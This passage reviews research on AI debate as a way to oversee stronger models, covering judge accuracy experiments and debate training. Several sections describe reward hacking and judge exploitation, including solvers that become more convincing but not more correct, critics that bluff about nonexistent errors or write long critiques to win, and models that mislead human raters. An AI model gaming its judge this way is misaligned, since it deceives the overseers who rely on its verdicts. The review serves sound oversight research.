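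A good protocol could still have settled some of the smaller facts, but the judge would eventually have had to estimate how likely a leaked virus was to surface first at the market. With no agreed figure to check against, the protocol would have treated that estimate as correct. The stability assumption doesn't help much here because it limits the damage from small errors in the probabilities, and Miller's estimate of how strongly the market evidence favoured an animal origin was more than 3,000 times Wilf's.

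Irving and colleagues recognised that debates are harder when a case combines many pieces of weak evidence. They proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it has overstated that confidence. They said this needed testing, because people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

People can reach the wrong total from correctly stated points if they treat related evidence as independent, which was the mistake behind Miller's joke odds in the COVID-19 debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the same mistake could turn correct research into overconfident safety assessments. A post of the same title adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can at least say that several parts are likely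 to fail together, but the human judge sees only the small claim at the end of the path, not how the evidence fits together.

The two careful readers who saw the same three reports ended at 98% and 11%. The theorems could hold with either reader as judge, but a perfect protocol would reward the debater who said the claim was probably true if the first reader were judging and the debater who said it was probably false if the second were.

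Developers could avoid this by including the weights in the question. "How likely is the claim if each report is four times as likely when the claim is true than when it is false?" has a definite answer once the starting odds are fixed, and developers could use a debate to check it. People would still need another way to decide whether four was the right number.

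## AI debaters before human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume ideal players. Researchers have also had existing AI models argue with each other and measured how often a judge picked the right answer. In the experiments below, the models followed written instructions to debate and did not learn from winning or losing.

### With and without a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave AI debaters much the same task that Michael and colleagues had given people. The debaters argued for three rounds about a story that the judge never saw. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument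 and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This made AI judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

Hiding the text from the judge favours debate, because the judge can hardly answer without the debaters' quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, science and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Against the stricter baseline of the same judge answering alone, debate did better when the text was hidden but had little or no advantage on most of the other tasks.

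Neither study found that extra rounds helped much. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues report that the number of turns had little effect.

### Removing the rebuttals

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate without rebuttals. It uses programming problems and grid-based logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers. One model, the proposer, writes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then make their case over two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

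They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, approving them all gives 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

Debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked something themselves.

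| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
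| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy. But the gains depend on the instructions, as a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain in the table from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims, for example by working through a counterexample, instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show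 whether either would be enough on its own. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

Where debate helped, the judge ended up almost exactly as accurate as the critic, so debate probably worked mainly by passing on the critic's opinion. Because these critics were free to give their own opinions, the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that has a reason to mislead.

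To test whether the rebuttals mattered, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The critic reads the solution before objecting, so this shorter version still contains one reply, and only the exchanges after it were found to make little difference.

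That is plausible when a judge can test an objection against the problem itself, because a good counterexample then needs no further defence. It may not hold for judges who can't. All three tests of the number of rounds used AI judges. Michael and colleagues suspected that human debaters avoid false claims partly because they expect to have to defend them. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether later rounds would be useful in training.

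### Do people correct their mistakes?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. Each of its 507 participants judged one case about a scientific or technological development. The researchers chose the participants so that roughly half started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

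Each participant then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the correct statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The other was that the government paid for research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose again. The debates used no hidden text or verified quotations.

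Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

However, the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, so a debate that merely confused them could have raised their accuracy. Of the 92 people in the group, 38 were right at the start and 53 at the end. If all of them had tossed a coin after reading, about 46 would have been right, a gain of 8, or roughly half the actual rise of 15.

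A better estimate, based on who changed their answers, is that regression towards chance could explain between a quarter and a half of the rise. Only 23 people switched, 19 from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a net gain of 15 right answers. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, 23 switches would have produced a net gain of about four. Calculating this separately for people with true and false general beliefs raises the figure to about seven.

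Two other groups, both of which started near 50%, provide a check. They read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The table gives the results up to that point, with the numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
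| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All who read a debate on the question | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Neither of the two extra groups improved significantly after correction for the number of tests. But the three groups together went from slightly below chance to clearly above it, which regression towards chance can't explain. A gain of about 10 points is probably a fairer estimate of the debates' effect than the first group's 16.

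The gain looks less impressive among people with false general beliefs, who most needed it. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with true general beliefs. Those with false beliefs improved more but were still wrong more often than right, and random switching could account for most of their improvement. The same was true of people with false beliefs in the other two groups, who also finished below 50%.

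Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit extended to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before reading. This difference is too small to rule out chance. The researchers wrote all the statements, using reliable sources for the true ones, but no specialist checked them.

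### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because many people have firm opinions about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judge could question them during three rounds.

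| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points, which could be due to chance). Debate improved both groups by 7 points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptics slightly better. The difference between the groups may not be real, since a statistical test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' beliefs was inconclusive. The 448 debates also came from only 68 people, so the results are not all independent.

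The main benefit of adding an opponent was that fewer people gave up a correct answer, since a lone adviser corrected mistakes about as often as a debate did. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions under both methods, but from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern. In their debate-only group, 21% of people went from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, compared with 20% and 23% in consultancy. Sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment were an exception, because their changes of mind were similar under the two methods.

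Debate also gave judges a somewhat better idea of how reliable their answers were. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy group, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. In the debate-only group, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, although very confident judges were overconfident under both methods.

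Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Those judges were much less accurate when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, while their accuracy in debate was more stable. The researchers did not test whether debate helps people with strong views on climate change.

### Voting helps, discussion does not

Carro and colleagues later sorted 216 of the people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When confident members' votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Both gains were statistically significant, but they are not separate evidence that debate works, because these are largely the same people as in the earlier table.

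Voting was about as accurate as arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 63% of the time. The confidence weights probably helped because confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. In the first two groups in the table, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate were right 74% of the time.

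Discussion among human judges did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two AI judges, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change in accuracy was significant.

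Groups do much better at Wason's card puzzle, where someone who has the answer can show why it is right. In this case, the participants had agreed not to look anything up, so someone who correctly remembered that supersonic airliners existed could not prove it to the others.

AI judges were worse at discussion in that they tended to give in to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5% of the time. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, but it barely changed when they didn't have to agree.

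Panels of seven judges drawn from several models became more accurate through discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is consistent with the theoretical worry about jurors who share a blind spot, but Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so the mixture of models may not be the reason for the improvement. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

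### AI judges and the beliefs they start with

Carro and colleagues wanted to study mistaken AI judges, but Claude Sonnet 4 already picked the right statement about 85% of the time before reading anything, which left little for a debate to correct. They therefore instructed each model to adopt either the true or the false general belief. The table shows the accuracy of five models before and after the debate.

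| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% to 93.4% | 13.1% to 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% to 99.5% | 16.7% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% to 94.9% | 17.7% to 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% to 100% | 6.1% to 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 3.5% to 20.2% |

Debate moved GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief it had started with, so the same transcripts left it almost always right when that belief was true and almost always wrong when it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the same directions, but its changes were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate from both starting points, but they were still wrong most of the time when they started with the false belief.

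This resembles the two readers whose views moved further apart after they saw the same reports, but there is a simpler explanation. The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. The model might have repeated a false answer to follow the first instruction, not because the debate had persuaded it. An AI judge with a mistaken belief from its own training might respond differently.

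When judges had no assigned belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to the other four. Smaller models did worse. Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it tended to pick whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side appeared first and 27.3% when it appeared second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect. Anyone using small models as judges should at least show them each debate in both orders and check whether the verdict changes.

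Rahman and colleagues had more success with assigned beliefs. They gave GPT-4o judges the personal details and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. Carro and colleagues suggest that AI judges can do better than people on such questions because the AI already knows many of the facts. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how well AI would judge questions it doesn't know the answer to.

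### Debaters who argue against their own view

In most of these experiments, one debater has to defend a false statement. An AI model may argue less well for a claim it would reject if asked directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models repeatedly for their opinions and kept the questions that the models answered consistently. The models then argued both sides, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

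All four models won more often when they defended the view they had stated. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which view the model held, it tended to rate those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers take the higher win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

That support is weak. The judge chose the same side on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of who argued for it. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, a model defending its own view will usually be defending the judge's view too, and will win even if it argues no better. This would also explain why the losing arguments could get higher ratings. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment could not measure whether the judge was right.

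Here too, when the two models spoke in turn, the judge generally favoured the second, which could answer what the first had just said. Having both sides write at the same time removes that advantage.

People who have to argue for a side can also become more attached to it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to argue for or against propositions such as compulsory school uniforms. Each participant debated in writing for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In three of the four versions of the experiment, participants' opinions tended to move towards the side they had been given, much as the law students' predictions did. The exception was the version in which GPT-4 knew the participant's age, politics and other personal details. GPT-4 was then more persuasive than a human opponent in 64%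 of the comparisons where the two differed.

### Rebutting conspiracy beliefs without an opponent

People who don't have to defend an assigned side may be easier to persuade, even when the belief being challenged is their own. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts would reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief with facts and evidence in a two-round written conversation, and the participants rated their confidence again. No second model defended the belief.

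Confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Describing GPT-4o as an expert rather than an AI made no significant difference, nor did having it write in a more human style. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. An earlier experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in 2024, also found that such conversations substantially and lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

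The 2025 figures may be somewhat too high. Boissin and colleagues kept only people whose starting confidence was at least 50, and some of them would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. The size of this effect is unknown because they describe no comparison group that talked about something else. The effect could not easily explain why confidence fell twice as far for conspiracy theories as for other beliefs, unless people's ratings of conspiracy theories are also less stable.

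These conversations are a form of consultancy in which the adviser always sides with expert opinion. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants who were right also persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer. But when a consultant argued against a correct answer, about half of the judges abandoned it. Boissin and colleagues could choose the right side for GPT-4o because experts had already settled the questions, which someone supervising an AI system on an open question can't do.

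## Debate as a training signal

None of those experiments trained the debaters, although training was the main purpose of debate in the 2018 proposal. Debate training is reinforcement learning over many thousands of debates. A model attempts a question several times, is rewarded for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce whatever was rewarded most. Winning arguments therefore become more common, whether or not they are true.

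Training a model against a judge makes the judge's present accuracy a poor guide to its future accuracy. Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a phrase that always fools the judge. Someone who checked a hundred verdicts would probably find at most one such mistake and call the judge reliable. But if the phrase becomes twice as common with every hundred steps of training, it will appear in 64% of answers after six hundred steps, even though the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call this judge exploitation, judge hacking or reward hacking.

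A model trained without an opponent can readily learn to convince its judge without becoming more correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics, using as the reward the verdicts of an AI judge that never saw the correct answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at 20%. Wrong answers that pass can look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes a model that correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. A judge several times the model's size accepted the answer.

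In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen and two colleagues gave the first evidence that training models to debate an opponent makes judges more accurate. For a reading task, they trained a small model to argue about stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4, could not see. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before training, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves.

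Rebuttal seems to have had little to do with this. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. An unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one, so hearing from both sides may have been enough. The debaters' arguments also worked about equally well on a second judge, but the consultants' arguments did not. That is encouraging but doesn't prove the debaters' arguments were sound, because Zhou found that wrong answers could fool other judges too. The researchers also assigned each debater a side, so they could not test whether training made a model's own answers more truthful.

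### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran that test at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They used problems similar to those in an American mathematics contest for strong school students. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both debaters. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. A training debate went as follows:

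1. Alice, the solver, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. In some versions, Alice writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the two debaters split the reward according to the verdicts. If six of the eight favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

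After training, the system answers questions without a debate, so only Alice's first step matters. For comparison, the team also trained a solver with no critic and another whose reward came from an answer key. In the other versions, they used the answer key only for measurement.

They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which shows how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. For example, if 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.58. If training leads the same judge to approve 74 of the correct ones and 22 of the wrong ones, the score falls to 0.24, while the share of verdicts that are right falls only from 85% to 77%.

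Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's score fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's score held up for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
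| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Using the answer key scored 4.7 points higher than using the judge alone. Debate, which added the critic, recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45%.

A gain of two points is modest, and it comes from only three training runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. The lasting accuracy probably matters more, because the table compares each method at its peak, and finding the peak requires an answer key. Developers without one wouldn't know when to stop, so without a critic they could easily train past the peak. However, the team used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so some of the apparent stability could be slower learning.

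Rewards mattered more than instructions. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and told others to attack every solution as strongly as possible. By the end of training, both kinds found fault whether or not there was much to find. In another test, the team instructed Alice, the solver, to give wrong answers. She learned to ignore this and reached nearly the same peak accuracy as before. It is reassuring that training overrode the solver's bad instructions, but it also overrode the good instructions given to the "Honest Broker" critics. Kenton and colleagues call the solver test mild, because misleading behaviour that a model has learned might be harder to train away than an instruction to mislead.

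### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before answering and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more. With both, the solver trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic alone.

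The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge, whose verdicts had already held up. An extra round may therefore be useful mainly when the judge can't work out the answer unaided. Elasky and colleagues had earlier found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts, but they were not training their debaters, so their tests would not have detected this.

In debates with the extra round and the weakened judge, Bob often bluffed about errors that did not exist, and Alice's rebuttals became accusatory. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details when it read all three turns, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a tentatively encouraging sign for additional rounds.

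It is less clear whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on how far the debaters' ability exceeds it. Wang trained two small models, without debate, against judges of several sizes. Within each family of judges, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. But in two planned comparisons, the judge with the bigger advantage over the model it was judging was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap in ability mattered. Twelve pairings of model and judge were too few to distinguish between the explanations, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas debate has to work when the judge is weaker.

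### Why critics need a word limit

All these results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. Kenton and colleagues limited them to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted part of Bob's reward if he went over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins every time, Alice earns as little for a right answer as for a wrong one, so the reward gives her no incentive to be accurate. The team now thinks judge exploitation is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

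The limit also restricts honest criticism. Bob can point out in a few words that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, but he may need several hundred to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who can't see it. Alice can therefore get away with any mistake that takes that long to explain. OpenAI's human debaters had a similar problem when they were given only 250 characters to clear up an ambiguous word.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton want Bob to behave like "a highly motivated defense attorney" who makes the strongest possible case even against a correct solution. They don't mind if he lies, as long as the pressure makes Alice's first answer more accurate. They are concerned that he often relied on emphatic language instead of finding real flaws. Bob also has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might choose.

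Part of the difficulty lies with the judge. In a separate experiment, the team used the answer key to train critics against a fixed solver. Critics rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right learned to do so fairly well, but critics rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The debating model can therefore recognise many errors that it struggles to convince the judge of.

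### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also in mathematics and with a weaker judge, but got a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation worsened during training.

These two findings are compatible, because a solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, when faced with many objections, accepts only 30% and 10%. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, the share of correct verdicts falls from about 83% to 45%. But the judge is then three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training still rewards the solver for getting the answer right. The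 verdicts would be nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution was correct.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why exploitation grew in one and not the other. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve and their judge could mostly grade before training began. They also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which Kenton and colleagues suspect was meant to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so inventing them may be the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they updated the whole model during training. But the word limits may matter as much as any of these differences, since Kenton and colleagues' critics also exploited the judge when they could write freely.

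### Does the critic have to learn too?

Training two players is slower and less stable than training one, so a fixed critic would be preferable if it were good enough. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this question in 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 questions, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They imitated training by selecting the texts that did best with the judge. Choosing the best of ten solutions, for example, optimizes the solver more strongly than choosing the better of two.

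Without a critic, stronger selection made the solver's programming answers more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made essentially no difference to the solver's accuracy. A rebuttal round helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about critics. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, so they think Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The two methods may test different things. Selection works on one question at a time, while a model in training can discover a trick that works on thousands of questions, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Kenton and colleagues also found signs that such tricks carry over to new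 problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems.

Training may not find a good strategy even when one has been proven to exist. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play prover-estimator debate about long stories, and the models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and what training can learn. However, their debaters started from a one-billion-parameter model, and they trained the estimator to match an AI model's verdicts instead of using the original protocol's rewards. More capable models might do better under the original rules.

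### From mathematics to disputed questions

Kenton and colleagues could see the judge failing only because they had an answer key. They doubt that their results will carry over easily to subjective questions, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible or flattering argument from a sound one. They also scored only final answers, so a solver could be marked correct despite faulty reasoning. For future work on tasks without answer keys, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. This would expose errors that the stronger judge can recognise, but not errors that both judges share.

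Their examples of such tasks include writing code that is easy to maintain and doing open-ended research. Some of these are hard to score automatically, but experienced people might largely agree about the results. Expert disputes are different, because informed judges disagree even after careful study. A solver trained on such disputes would learn to weigh evidence the way its judge does. Since the finished system answers without a debate, its users would see one side of an unresolved dispute and none of the objections.

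The debaters may not know the answer either, and a dispute over an earlier paper shows why that matters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training with human feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2026) found that, on the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The AI judge used in training had not seen the stories at all.

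When Fluri and colleagues restored the text for both the model and the judge and made some other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one version of the experiment and did not test human judges. Still, no reward can teach a model to be right if neither the model nor the judge has the means to work out the answer. Restoring the missing pages solves this problem for a shortened story, but there is no equivalent text to restore for a question like Newcomb's problem.
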